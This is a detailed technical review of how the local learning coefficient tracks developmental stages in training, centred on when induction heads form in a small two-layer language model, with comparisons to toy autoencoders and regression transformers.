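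The LLC of the dominant minimum changes in steps as $n$ increases. If training works in a similar way, the LLC should change while the model moves from one solution to the next and level off while it stays near one. Hoogland and colleagues expect these transitions to be gradual in larger models and the plateaus between them to be brief. They therefore treat each transition as a stage and each plateau as the boundary between two stages, and they locate the plateaus using the slope of a smoothed LLC curve.

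Even if training does work this way, a point of zero slope is weak evidence that the model has paused near a minimum, because any smooth curve that rises and then falls has zero slope at the top. Two of the four boundaries in the main language-model run are turning points of this kind, at the start and end of a stage in which the LLC falls. A model that pauses near a minimum should also stop improving for a while. In a small transformer trained on linear regression, the first two boundaries are clearly visible in the loss curve, but Hoogland and colleagues note that this is not the case in the language model.

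### Posteriors and training runs

A posterior covers the whole weight space at once, so its mass can shift to a distant region as soon as the free energies cross. Gradient descent has to move a single point there, and each step depends only on the gradient at the current point. The number of training steps also plays a different role from the number of samples in the formula, and Cullen and colleagues do not equate the two. They use the theory to say which of two solutions is statistically preferred, and leave it to experiment to determine when training moves between them.

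Researchers who use the theory generally acknowledge that it has not been proven to apply to gradient descent. *Patterning* calls the assumption that gradient descent finds the solutions favored by the posterior "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes the theory's link to stages in ordinary training as conjectural. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to treat the optimizer's path as if it were Bayesian learning, derive predictions, and test them on real networks.

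The most direct comparison comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input, with six inputs and only two hidden dimensions. Each input has a vector in the plane, and in good solutions these vectors form regular polygons. A 5-gon represents five of the inputs and ignores the sixth, while a 6-gon represents them all. The network is small enough that the team could work out the exact loss and LLC of some of these solutions:

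| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| 5-gon with one positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon pins down three parameters that were free before, each of which adds 1/2 to the LLC. With an estimate of the prior's contribution included, the free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at $n=601$. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each of a range of sizes and saw the switch between 600 and 700. Without the prior's contribution, the prediction would have been about 445, so the smaller terms matter at this scale. (The prediction uses the full squared error as the loss. The probability model printed in the paper would halve it and put the switch near 1,320, so the sampling presumably used a different scale.)

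They then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 1,000 samples, starting near a 4-gon to make transitions easier to see. The loss stayed level at values matching the known polygons, then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped with each drop. Chen and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases". Only seven runs in a batch of 30 made any transition, but another 400 runs, started from posterior samples, also spent most of their time on plateaus at the known solutions.

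The same solutions shape both gradient descent and the posterior, but the transitions between them differ. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest transition in the posterior. With 1,000 samples, the 6-gon dominates the posterior, yet none of the training transitions they recorded ended at it. They suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, or that the transition is possible but very unlikely at any given step.

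They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. Their calculations support this for all the observed transitions except two, which were inconclusive. The support is limited because some of the predicted crossings fall at small sample sizes. The crossing for the move from a 4-gon to the 5-gon, for example, is at about 380 samples, and they advise against reading much into their comparison of theory and sampling below 400.

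In the toy model, the 5-gon with one positive bias and the 6-gon have the same LLC, so a network that moved from the first to the second would improve while its LLC stayed flat.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) later extended the comparison to transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer models on sequences of examples generated by hidden linear rules. A model can memorize the rules in its training set or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. Memorizing gives the lower loss, but the advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. With an intermediate number of rules, the models first approached ridge regression and then turned toward memorizing.

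The crossing would lead us to expect this if ridge regression is the simpler solution, which Carroll and colleagues support with LLC estimates. A smaller difference in loss should also delay the crossing, and models trained on more rules did move further toward ridge regression before turning away. The result makes the trade-off more plausible as a description of transformer training, but it doesn't explain why training steps should act like samples.

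*Almost Bayesian* (2025) models the late phase of SGD as a diffusion in which some regions are harder to reach than others. Its long-run distribution is the Bayesian posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is, which depends on the learning coefficient. That would connect SGD to Bayesian learning near the end of training, but we can infer little from a long-run distribution about the order and timing of earlier stages.

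### Checkpoints that are not minima

At a mid-training checkpoint, the loss still slopes downward in some directions. The sampling chains will probably follow the slope to lower losses, which could make the estimated learning coefficient negative.

Hoogland and colleagues defend their estimates with empirical evidence. Lau and colleagues had recovered the correct coefficients at weights found by training, which may not have been exact minima. Chen and colleagues had got sensible values throughout training in the autoencoder, although the estimates for some of the most degenerate polygons were negative, but still in the right order. In the transformers, the estimates were stable at every stage as long as the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough. Hoogland and colleagues call it "a priori quite surprising" that the procedure works far from a minimum, and leave explaining it as an open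 problem.

A strong pull toward the checkpoint reduces the effect of a nonzero slope on the estimate. In a direction where the loss has slope $g$ and no curvature, the samples center on a point $n\beta g/\gamma$ downhill from the checkpoint, which changes the estimate by $-(n\beta)^2g^2/\gamma$. With the settings for the two-layer model, this is $-4.7\,g^2$, and positive curvature makes the effect smaller. A slope of 0.6 would lower the estimate by up to 1.7. That is tiny compared with the rise of about 58 over training, but it is about as large as the fall in the one stage where the language model's estimate decreases. The stability of the estimates therefore supports the large movements of the curve more than the small ones. It also doesn't show that the number is a learning coefficient, since a strong enough pull would give stable estimates anywhere.

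Hoogland and colleagues speculated that the estimator might be measuring the LLC of a different loss function, one that does have a critical point at the checkpoint. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, propose a candidate. They start from a table of the probabilities that each context is followed by each continuation, and use singular value decomposition to split it into patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. In a large collection of text, one strong mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". In the simplest case, a mode is a pair of tokens in which the first is always followed by the second, and the second never appears anywhere else. The strength of that mode is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with probability 1 in 10,000 has strength 0.01.

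Dropping all modes below some cutoff gives a simplified distribution of text with its own loss function, the effective loss. Chen and Murfet prove that LLC estimates for the effective loss and the true loss differ by at most a bounded error if the model is insensitive to the missing modes, meaning that these modes barely affect the loss or its gradient anywhere the SGLD chains go. The proof compares two chains that receive the same noise, one following each loss. The gradients of the two losses are nearly equal and the spring pulls both chains toward the checkpoint, so the chains stay close together.

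A model that has learned the common patterns but not yet the rare ones may then be near a minimum of the effective loss but not at a minimum of the true loss. Chen and Murfet consider this more reasonable than assuming the model is at a minimum of the true loss, but write that they "do not completely resolve this point".

Their theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the gradient does not change too quickly as the weights move, which in practice limits the curvature to less than $\gamma/(n\beta)$. For settings they had used on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the limit is 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a figure of 150 for a small image-recognition network. With the settings for the two-layer language model, the limit is 4.6, and a direction with that curvature contributes only half its full amount to the estimate. The theorem therefore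 covers only cases where the spring is stronger than the curvature in every direction, and in those cases the estimate is a poor guide to the true coefficient.

The modes account also complicates the argument for plateaus. The free energy formula compares different minima of one fixed loss, whereas the effective loss changes as the model learns more modes. Even if every checkpoint were a minimum of its own effective loss, that would make each estimate meaningful but wouldn't explain why the curve should level off between stages. The cutoff also depends on the sampling, since a higher $n\beta$ makes the estimate sensitive to rarer patterns. Changing $n\beta$ could therefore in principle move the plateaus, and Chen and Murfet note that researchers have hardly studied its effect beyond tuning.

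### When the coefficient falls

The basic crossing always raises the LLC. Without the smaller terms, the free energies of two minima are equal when

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=-\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell},$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta\ell$ are the changes in LLC and loss from the first minimum to the second. The left side is positive, so if the loss falls, the LLC has to rise. A minimum with both a lower loss and a lower LLC has the lower free energy at every sample size, and the posterior would have favored it from the start.

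The smaller terms allow exceptions. If B's loss were 0.1 lower than A's and its LLC 10 lower, but the prior added 100 to B's free energy relative to A's, the posterior would still switch from A to B, at about $n=400$. Hoogland and colleagues accept that such terms may play a role, but nobody has calculated them for a transformer.

The LLC can also fall during a stage. In the regression transformer, the estimate fell by 56 over two consecutive stages, while the loss decreased by only 0.12. At constant loss, a lower LLC means a lower free energy, so the formula is consistent with this drop. But it doesn't explain why the drop didn't happen sooner, because the more degenerate solution is preferable at any sample size. Hoogland and colleagues add that theories of deep linear networks also predict only growing complexity, and they call fully explaining these stages an open problem.

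Grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later, raises the same difficulty. Cullen and colleagues describe it as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower LLC and nearly the same training loss. They attribute the delay to the optimizer, which takes a long time to get from the first solution to the second.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, describes a mechanism that could drive such a move. He studies noisy gradient descent that starts at zero loss, in the limit of a small learning rate. The earlier example, $w_1^2w_2^4$, is zero along both axes. Away from the origin, the LLC is 1/2 on the axis where $w_1=0$ and 1/4 on the axis where $w_2=0$.

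Noise moves the weights back and forth along the first axis. The width of the low-loss valley around this axis is proportional to $1/w_2^2$, so the valley widens toward the origin, and random motion produces an average drift of $-2/w_2$ in that direction. The drift grows without limit as the weights approach the origin. They reach it, pass onto the second axis and stay there. This move halves the LLC without changing the loss.

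Larsson derives this example heuristically. For general losses, he proves that the dynamics have a candidate limit on each set of points with the same LLC and multiplicity, but not that the process converges to it. His results require a fixed dataset and noise that is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of the noise in ordinary SGD. They cover movement among minima with equal loss, and he leaves open whether something similar holds near those minima. Applying the theory to the language model would require such an extension, because the model's loss fell by 0.18 nats during the stage when its estimated LLC decreased.

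## Where in the learning coefficient curve do induction heads form, and does the boundary recur?

In the main language-model run, induction heads form while the estimated LLC rises from a low point at step 8,500 to a plateau at step 17,000, about a third of the way through training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues first described this run in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) and revised that account in their 2025 paper. The low point is less well established than the rise that follows it, because it moves or disappears in some other runs and under other sampler settings.

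### The run

The model has 3,355,016 parameters, about 84 percent of which are in the token embedding, positional embedding and unembedding matrices. Nearly all the rest are in two layers of eight attention heads each, with roughly 33,000 weights per head. The trained model has two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, and two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. These four heads form the induction circuit and contain about 4 percent of the model's weights.

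The training text came from a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. Each step used a batch of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 102,400 tokens. Over 50,000 steps, the model made a single pass through about 5.1 billion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint every 10 steps but used one every 100 steps for most analyses.

The learning rate stayed at 0.001 throughout this run, so a change in learning rate can't have caused any of the boundaries. That explanation remains possible for Olsson and colleagues' small models.

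### Placing the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues reduce the noise in the LLC estimates by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves. They then compute the slope of the smoothed curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. A boundary is a checkpoint where this slope is zero.

At a peak or a low point, the slope changes sign, so the boundary is easy to find. If the curve only flattens between two rises, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it. In that case, the team accepts a checkpoint if the absolute value of the slope is below a set tolerance and the curve is flatter there than at the neighboring checkpoints. Without the second condition, several checkpoints in a row could count as separate boundaries.

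Using log time does not move the exact zeros, because

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t}=t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt}.$$

Measuring the slope in log time affects which parts of the curve count as near-plateaus, because a fixed tolerance is much stricter late in training. A rise in the learning coefficient of 1 per 1,000 steps has a log-time slope of 0.9 at step 900 but 17 at step 17,000.

In the main run, the learning coefficient estimate peaks at step 6,500 and reaches its low point at 8,500. It rises both before and after the other two boundaries, at 900 and 17,000, so those two probably depend on the tolerance. The stage in which induction heads form starts at the low point and ends at the near-plateau at 17,000.

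Checkpoint spacing and smoothing also matter. The fall from step 6,500 to step 8,500 covers only about 20 checkpoints at the usual spacing, and heavy smoothing could erase it. Hoogland and colleagues also think that their tokenizer's small vocabulary makes the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because individual bigrams are more frequent when there are fewer different tokens. They list the choices that the procedure depends on but do not report how far the boundaries move when those choices change.

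Unlike the 2022 window, which Olsson and colleagues defined by the slope of the ICL score, the procedure uses no information about behavior or attention heads, so any match between a stage and the formation of induction heads is an empirical finding. However, such a rule can miss changes inside the model. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) places stage boundaries partly by eye, using visible changes in the heads' weight matrices. Boundaries based only on peaks and low points in the measured curves would have missed a stage in which two heads handled overlapping parts of the vocabulary.

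The procedure also works only in hindsight, since nobody can recognize a low point until the curve has turned upward. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched transitions in the LLC to known events after training finished, but have not yet predicted a transition.

### The five stages

| Stage | Steps | Tokens read (billions) | Change in test loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
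| LM1 | 0–900 | 0–0.09 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.12 | −0.34 | +1.77 |

Hoogland and colleagues associate LM1 with bigrams, LM2 with longer common sequences and LM3 with the first signs of previous-token heads. In LM4, the prefix-matching scores of heads 1:6 and 1:7 begin to rise at different times, and the ICL score falls. The team found no significant changes in LM5. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which adopts the same five stages, still describes the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

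The stages have very different lengths, so the changes given here are averages per doubling of training time. The loss fell by 0.43 nats in LM2, 0.47 in LM3, 0.40 in LM4 and 0.22 in LM5. The first three rates are too similar to justify separating those stages. The estimated LLC changed by +7.9, −4.1, +8.6 and +1.1 over the same four stages, so its fall in LM3 distinguishes that stage from the ones on either side. Averages can hide short-lived features, however, and Hoogland and colleagues mention a noticeable bump in the loss curve after the fall in the estimated LLC.

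### Comparing the timing with 2022

LM4 runs from about 0.87 to 1.74 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues (2022) gave two ranges for their phase change, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in general and 1 to 3 billion for their small models. LM4 overlaps the first part of the small-model range and ends before the general range begins. The relative widths are similar, since the number of tokens doubles during both LM4 and the general range and triples during the small-model range.

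Token counts are only a rough basis for this comparison. A tokenizer with 5,000 tokens cuts text into smaller pieces than one with 50,000, so the same number of tokens covers less text. The size of the batches matters as well. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for the number of training steps $U$ before induction heads emerge, given $B$ sequences per batch and a context of $C$ tokens:

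$$U\approx e^{13.54}\,B^{-0.47}\,C^{-0.59}.$$

According to this formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 28 percent but raises the number of tokens by 44 percent. Two models that differ only in batch size could therefore form induction heads at quite different token counts.

For batches of 100 and a context of 1,024, the formula gives about 1,500 steps, far fewer than the 8,500 at which LM4 begins. The models behind the formula may differ in architecture, learning rate or the criterion for emergence, so the mismatch is not evidence against either result, but the formula cannot be used to check the timing of LM4. Within a fixed setup, the emergence step seems fairly stable, with a standard deviation of about 2 to 16 percent over three random seeds, depending on the batch and context size.

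### What happens to perturbed weights

Dividing the estimated LLC by $n\beta=21.7$ gives the average loss of the sampled (perturbed) weights minus the checkpoint's loss. For each stage, adding the change in this difference to the change in the checkpoint's loss gives the approximate change in the sampled weights' average loss.

| Stage | Change in checkpoint loss | Change in estimated LLC ÷ 21.7 | Approximate change in perturbed loss |
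|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | −2.33 | +1.22 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | −1.22 | +1.04 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | −0.34 | +0.08 | −0.26 |

Hoogland and colleagues do not make this calculation. Its results are approximate because the changes in checkpoint loss come from 512 test sequences, while the sampler uses batches from another part of the Pile. Errors of a few hundredths of a nat would not be surprising.

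In LM4, the checkpoint improved by 0.40 nats, but the average perturbed model barely improved. Random changes of the size the sampler makes evidently cancel nearly all of the model's gain in this stage. That would make sense if the gain came mainly from the induction circuit, which fails if either of its two layers stops working. The calculation cannot show that induction was responsible, because it covers everything the model learned between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Measuring the prefix-matching scores of the perturbed models would test this directly.

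Over LM4 as a whole, the estimated LLC is therefore close to an inverted loss curve. The estimate rose by 8.62 because the checkpoint's loss fell while the perturbed loss stayed constant, so the rise can be calculated from the checkpoint's loss alone.

During LM3, the checkpoint's loss fell by 0.18 nats and the perturbed models' loss fell by 0.25 nats, so the model improved while becoming less sensitive to perturbation. The entire fall in the estimated LLC during this stage comes from that difference of only 0.07 nats.

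Since $n\beta$ is fixed, the estimated LLC plateaus whenever the checkpoint's loss and the perturbed loss change at the same rate, even if both are still falling. This is why the language model can pass through such a plateau without any visible pause in its loss curve.

### How local is the measurement?

The height of the curve shows how much the sampler's perturbations raise the loss. In the plot of five training runs, the estimated LLC axis is marked from 75 to 150. An estimate of 75 means that the perturbed models' loss is on average 3.5 nats higher than the checkpoint's, and an estimate of 150 means it is 6.9 nats higher.

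The loss axis in the same plot is marked from 3 to 5. If a trained model has a loss of about 3, a learning coefficient estimate of around 120 means that the average perturbed model has a loss of 8.5 nats, the same as uniform guessing. The estimate rises over training, so late checkpoints fall in the upper part of its range, and their perturbed models may well do this badly on average.

The step size may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues, who studied the same run, found that the curvature in the steepest direction reached about 5,000 at its highest, although it was much lower for most of training. In a quadratic valley, an SGLD chain with the settings used here is stable only if the curvature is below

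$$\frac{1}{21.7}\Big(\frac{4}{0.001}-100\Big)\approx 180.$$

In a steeper direction, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther up the opposite side. The chain climbs until it reaches weights where the loss no longer grows quadratically. The curvature estimate is rough because it comes from very few text samples, but it suggests that the sampler could not have stayed near the bottom of the steepest valleys at some checkpoints.

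The estimate can still change systematically during training, because the same kind of damage raises the loss more when a model has learned more. A rise in the estimate during LM4 is compatible with the formation of a fragile new circuit, even if the true LLC rose by a different amount or not at all.

### Other training runs

One run is limited evidence that the match between LM4 and the formation of induction heads is more than luck. LM4 covers one of the nearly six doublings of training time between step 900 and the end. If induction heads had started forming at a random point on that logarithmic scale, they would have done so during LM4 about one time in six.

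Hoogland and colleagues trained the same architecture with five seeds, varying the initial weights and the order of the batches. They report that LM1 to LM4 appear in all five runs. In three runs, the procedure also divides LM5 into two stages, but the estimates are noisy late in training, and the researchers draw no conclusions from this division.

For these runs, the paper plots the loss and the estimated LLC but not the prefix-matching scores. The plots show that the stages of the curve recur, but not that induction heads start to form at the same place on the curve each time.

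Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the same setup as the main run. The main run and one of the new models developed two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two models developed one of each. But some of the runs had no LM3, meaning that the estimated LLC of the whole model never fell between LM2 and LM4.

This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result. The boundary procedure can find a stage even if the curve only flattens, so Hoogland and colleagues could have identified LM3 in a run where the estimate did not fall. The two teams may have used different seeds, and they did use different sampler settings. Even in the runs without a fall, Wang and colleagues found that estimates restricted to the heads that handle multigrams began to decrease after LM2. The total estimate may not show a decrease in some heads if other parts of the model are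 becoming more complex.

The fall in the language model's estimated learning coefficient may recur less reliably than the rest of the curve because it is small, at only 1.57. In the transformers trained on linear regression, all five seeds showed all five stages, and the estimate falls by 56 over two stages in the run that Hoogland and colleagues describe in detail. The regression estimates had an average standard deviation of 4.2 across seeds, but there is no comparable figure for the language model.

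The fall of 1.57 could still be real. All checkpoints receive the same batches and injected noise, so many of the errors should cancel when comparing two checkpoints. But a small difference could also be specific to that sequence of batches and noise. Repeating the estimates around steps 6,500 and 8,500 with several noise seeds would settle this and take little compute.

### The same weights under other settings

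Wang and colleagues also remeasured the main run with new sampler settings and many kinds of text. The checkpoints were the same, so any change in the curve must come from the measurement.

| Settings | Text used for the estimate | Falling stage |
|---|---|---|
| $n\beta=21.7$, $\gamma=100$, 20 chains | Pile | Steps 6,500–8,500 |
| $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=200$, 4 chains | Pile, Wikipedia articles | About steps 5,500–8,000 |
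| $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=200$, 4 chains | Abstracts of scientific papers | Deeper, and continues further into LM4 |
| $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=200$, 4 chains | TinyStories (simple short stories), other human languages, program code | Flat for many of these datasets |

Except for program code, the new curves mostly looked like the original shifted up or down. The broad shape is therefore robust to the choice of text, though the details around LM3 depend on it.

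Wang and colleagues think that the changes in LM3 come more from the sampler than from the text. They point to a slight increase in $n\beta$ from 23 to 30, although the stage paper lists the earlier value as 21.7. They also doubled the spring stiffness $\gamma$ and used a fifth as many chains, which could also have contributed. For a quadratic loss, the estimate depends on the ratio of $n\beta$ to $\gamma$, which fell from 0.217 to 0.15. Overall, the new settings kept the samples closer to the checkpoint.

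The sampler's settings are a good explanation for the earlier fall on the Pile, where the kind of text had not changed. They cannot explain why the learning coefficient fell far on scientific abstracts but stayed flat on TinyStories, because both measurements used the same settings. The text must also matter, or at least determine how strongly the settings affect the result.

### How much of the lower boundary remains

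Two other measurements of the main run give conflicting evidence about the boundary at step 8,500. For the first, reported in the 2024 version of the stage paper, Hoogland and colleagues recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs throughout training and projected them onto the three directions in which they varied most, which captured 78 percent of the variation. They then looked for steps at which the path turned sharply around a fixed point. Projections of random walks can also curve in regular ways, so the researchers accepted a turn only if it appeared at the same time in every pair of directions.

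Two such turns appear, at about step 7,000 and step 17,700, close to the start of LM3 and the end of LM4. There is no turn near step 8,500, the boundary between LM3 and LM4. Judged by the model's outputs, the two stages therefore look like one continuous period in which both halves of the induction circuit form.

The trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, shows the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues found that it marks the boundary between LM3 and LM4 but not between LM2 and LM3. They regard agreement between the trace and the LLC as significant because the trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses gradients at many nearby points. Errors in the two methods are indeed unlikely to coincide. But in directions of low curvature, the estimated LLC is roughly proportional to the trace, so we should expect some agreement even if neither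 curve has much to do with degeneracy.

A low point in the curve is also not specific to induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model on the same kind of text, and its estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. A bump in the loss followed, as in the two-layer model. A one-layer model of this design cannot form an induction circuit, so something else, which the team did not investigate, must have caused the fall.

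The lower boundary of LM4 is best treated as the approximate point where the estimated LLC starts to rise, around step 8,000 to 8,500 on Pile text in the main run. In that run, with the original settings, induction heads form between two plateaus. In a run where the estimate never falls, the first plateau may be only a slowdown, and whether it counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance. If the curve does not slow down enough, LM2 and LM4 merge into a single rise, and the estimated LLC no longer shows when induction heads begin to form.

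## What did the model learn before its induction heads appeared?

By step 8,500 of the main run, when the prefix-matching scores of heads 1:6 and 1:7 begin to rise, the model's loss has already fallen by 3.7 nats, and it falls by only 0.7 more in the rest of training. To find out what the model had learned by then, Hoogland and colleagues examined its outputs, attention patterns and weights at successive checkpoints. These measurements do not use the LLC, so the order of events does not depend on where the stage boundaries fall.

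### Pairs of tokens

The model's first big gain comes from bigrams. Predicting them needs no attention, because the embedding and unembedding matrices can map each token directly to its likely successors. To track this, the team counted how often each token $t'$ follows each token $t$ in the training data, which gives a distribution $\tilde q(t'\mid t)$. The bigram score at a position is the cross entropy between that distribution and the model's prediction $p$:

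$$B=-\sum_{t'}\tilde q(t'\mid t)\,\log p(t'\mid \text{context}).$$

The score is an average over 5,000 fixed positions. It would reach its minimum, the entropy of the bigram distribution, if the model's predictions matched the bigram frequencies exactly.

The score falls during LM1 and reaches its minimum near step 900, 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Over the same period, the model gets better at completing words such as "ab/out", "mot/ion" and "strugg/le". LM1 takes up less than 2 percent of the training steps but accounts for more than half of the total fall in loss.

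The score gets worse after step 900. This can happen without the model forgetting its bigrams, because a model that also uses earlier tokens should make predictions that differ from the bigram frequencies. The minimum is the point at which the model most resembles a table of bigrams. The remaining 0.3 nats could come from context that the model already uses or from rare bigrams that it hasn't learned yet, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Some bigrams may still be unlearned because a vocabulary of 5,000 allows 25 million pairs, and the model has been trained on only 92 million tokens.

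*Embryology of a Language Model*, a later analysis of the same run, suggests that the attention heads had barely specialized by this point. It uses susceptibilities, which measure how strongly each head's weights are tied to the prediction of a particular token in context. At step 900, 98.8 percent of the variation in these measurements lies along a single direction, and different kinds of tokens, such as word endings, numbers and repeated pairs, are hardly separated. The different kinds move apart rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000.

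### Why longer sequences need position

After bigrams, the model learns longer common sequences. For example, the tokenizer splits "Python" into "P", "y", "th" and "on". Many tokens can plausibly follow "th", and "on" becomes likely only when "th" comes right after "P" and "y". A context of several hundred tokens probably contains other copies of "P" and "y", and a first-layer head that compares only token identities gives every copy of "y" the same attention. To pick out the copy right before "th", the head must also use token positions.

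This model gets positional information from the positional embedding, a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions, which the heads use only in their queries and keys. Hoogland and colleagues set these vectors to zero and measured the test loss at 13 positions between the 1st and the 1,000th token. Until about step 900, this made almost no difference to the loss at any of the 13 positions. After that, it visibly increased the loss.

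By step 6,400, the positional embedding vectors also seem to lie close to a line, possibly a curved one, in the model's 256-dimensional space. One direction accounts for 94.2 percent of their variance, compared with about 61 percent for a random walk. Hoogland and colleagues note that this arrangement would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

A short calculation shows why, and also why a previous-token head is harder to form. Suppose the position vectors are evenly spaced along a straight line. For a given query, the positional part of the attention score then increases by a fixed amount $k$ from each position to the next. In a long context, the share of attention that goes to the token $r$ places back is about

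$$A_r=(1-e^{-k})\,e^{-kr}.$$

With $k=0.5$, the current token gets 39 percent of the attention and the three tokens before it get 24, 14 and 9 percent, which is a useful pattern for predicting n-grams. But the current token always gets more attention than the previous one, whose share never exceeds 25 percent. A head that attends mainly to the previous token needs something more, such as a bend in the line or a way to avoid the current token. This may be one reason the model learns n-grams before it has previous-token heads.

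The line begins to form before removing it has any visible effect. Judging by the scales of the published plots, the leading direction accounts for 2 to 3 percent of the variance at step 400 and roughly half at step 800. Position must already have affected the loss somewhat by then, or training would not have arranged the vectors this way.

### Measuring n-grams

To choose common n-grams, the team used GPT-2's full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which its designers built by repeatedly merging frequent pairs. Earlier entries therefore tend to be more common. The team split these entries with the model's own smaller tokenizer and kept the first 1,000 sequences of each length $n$. The n-gram score is

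$$\frac{\ell^{\,n}_{\text{test}}}{\ell^{\,n}_{\text{gram}}},$$

where the denominator is the average loss on the last token of these n-grams and the numerator is the average loss at the same position in ordinary text. If the model only became better at using context in general, both losses would fall and the ratio might not change. During LM2, the score for 3-grams and 4-grams rises to several times its baseline of 1. Predictions improve in words such as "dat/ab/ase" and "S/up/reme".

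The ratio exaggerates late progress, since it doubles when the n-gram loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1 nats just as it does when the loss falls from 2 to 1. The test also presents each n-gram without surrounding text. A head that has learned only that "S" anywhere before "up" makes "reme" more likely would do well, even though this is a skip-trigram and doesn't require the tokens to be adjacent. Hoogland and colleagues don't rule out that skip-trigrams are part of LM2. The positional ablation is better evidence that the model has started to use token order, because it measures the loss on ordinary text.

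Attention to the previous token also increases in LM2, but in second-layer heads. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this helps with n-grams. These heads can't supply the first half of an induction circuit, which has to be in the first layer so that the induction head can read its output.

### An early link between the layers

The earliest sign of the induction circuit is in the weights. Near the start of LM2, heads 1:6 and 1:7 begin to K-compose with first-layer heads, meaning their keys increasingly read from the dimensions those heads write to. The attention patterns of the previous-token heads start to change only after step 6,500, and those of the induction heads only after step 8,500. K-composition therefore begins more than 5,000 steps before the circuit is visible in either group's attention patterns.

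The K-composition scores in the published plots lie between 0 and 0.20, and a rise of a few hundredths is substantial. For random matrices in a model of this width, the expected score is about $1/\sqrt{256}=0.06$. Each head works with 32 dimensions. If the later head reads exactly the dimensions that the earlier one writes, and both use all 32 equally, the score is $1/\sqrt{32}=0.18$. Scores can go higher when a few dimensions dominate.

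Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the induction circuit are in place well before they are visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The timing supports this, but the early link is not specific to induction, because the two future induction heads first compose with first-layer heads more generally. Their composition scores with other heads drop only in later stages, while they continue to compose with 0:1 and 0:4, which become the previous-token heads.

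Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and checked which predictions worsened most. They found that at step 8,500, the future previous-token heads and induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. The early composition between them may have helped with those predictions, and training may have later adapted the same connection for induction. For example, a second-layer head could use it to recognize a familiar sequence of three or four tokens.

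The K-composition score can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures how much one head reads from another but not what it reads. The eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues applied to a trained model would help. If the eigenvalues of the matching term become mostly positive soon after step 900, the heads are already learning to match identical tokens. If that happens only around step 8,500, the early link probably had another use.

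Wang and colleagues found that K-composition among the multigram heads fell during LM2, so the rise for the future induction heads wasn't part of a trend across all heads. This counts against the alternative explanation that all heads gradually come to use the same few important dimensions of the residual stream, which would raise their composition scores even if they didn't work together.

### Previous-token heads and the fall in LM3

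The previous-token scores of 0:1 and 0:4 start rising in LM3 and keep rising through LM4. The test uses random tokens, so a head that attends to the previous token only within familiar n-grams would score low. These two heads started out handling simple n-grams, so they may have attended to the previous token in ordinary text before LM3. The scores show when that attention became general enough to support induction on arbitrary tokens.

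During the same stage, the estimated LLC falls by 1.57. If three of the model's 3.36 million weights had affected the loss quadratically and then stopped affecting it, the true LLC would fall by 1.5. A slight decrease in curvature across many directions could lower the estimate by the same amount. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may have to do with the interaction between heads, but leave the question of how to future work.

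Their linear regression transformer provides more evidence. Its LLC estimate falls much further, and many of the weights that scale vectors in the normalization layers shrink to zero. Any weights that multiply the affected dimensions then stop mattering, which should lower the LLC. The team considers this explanation suggestive rather than proven, and reports no similar collapse in the language model.

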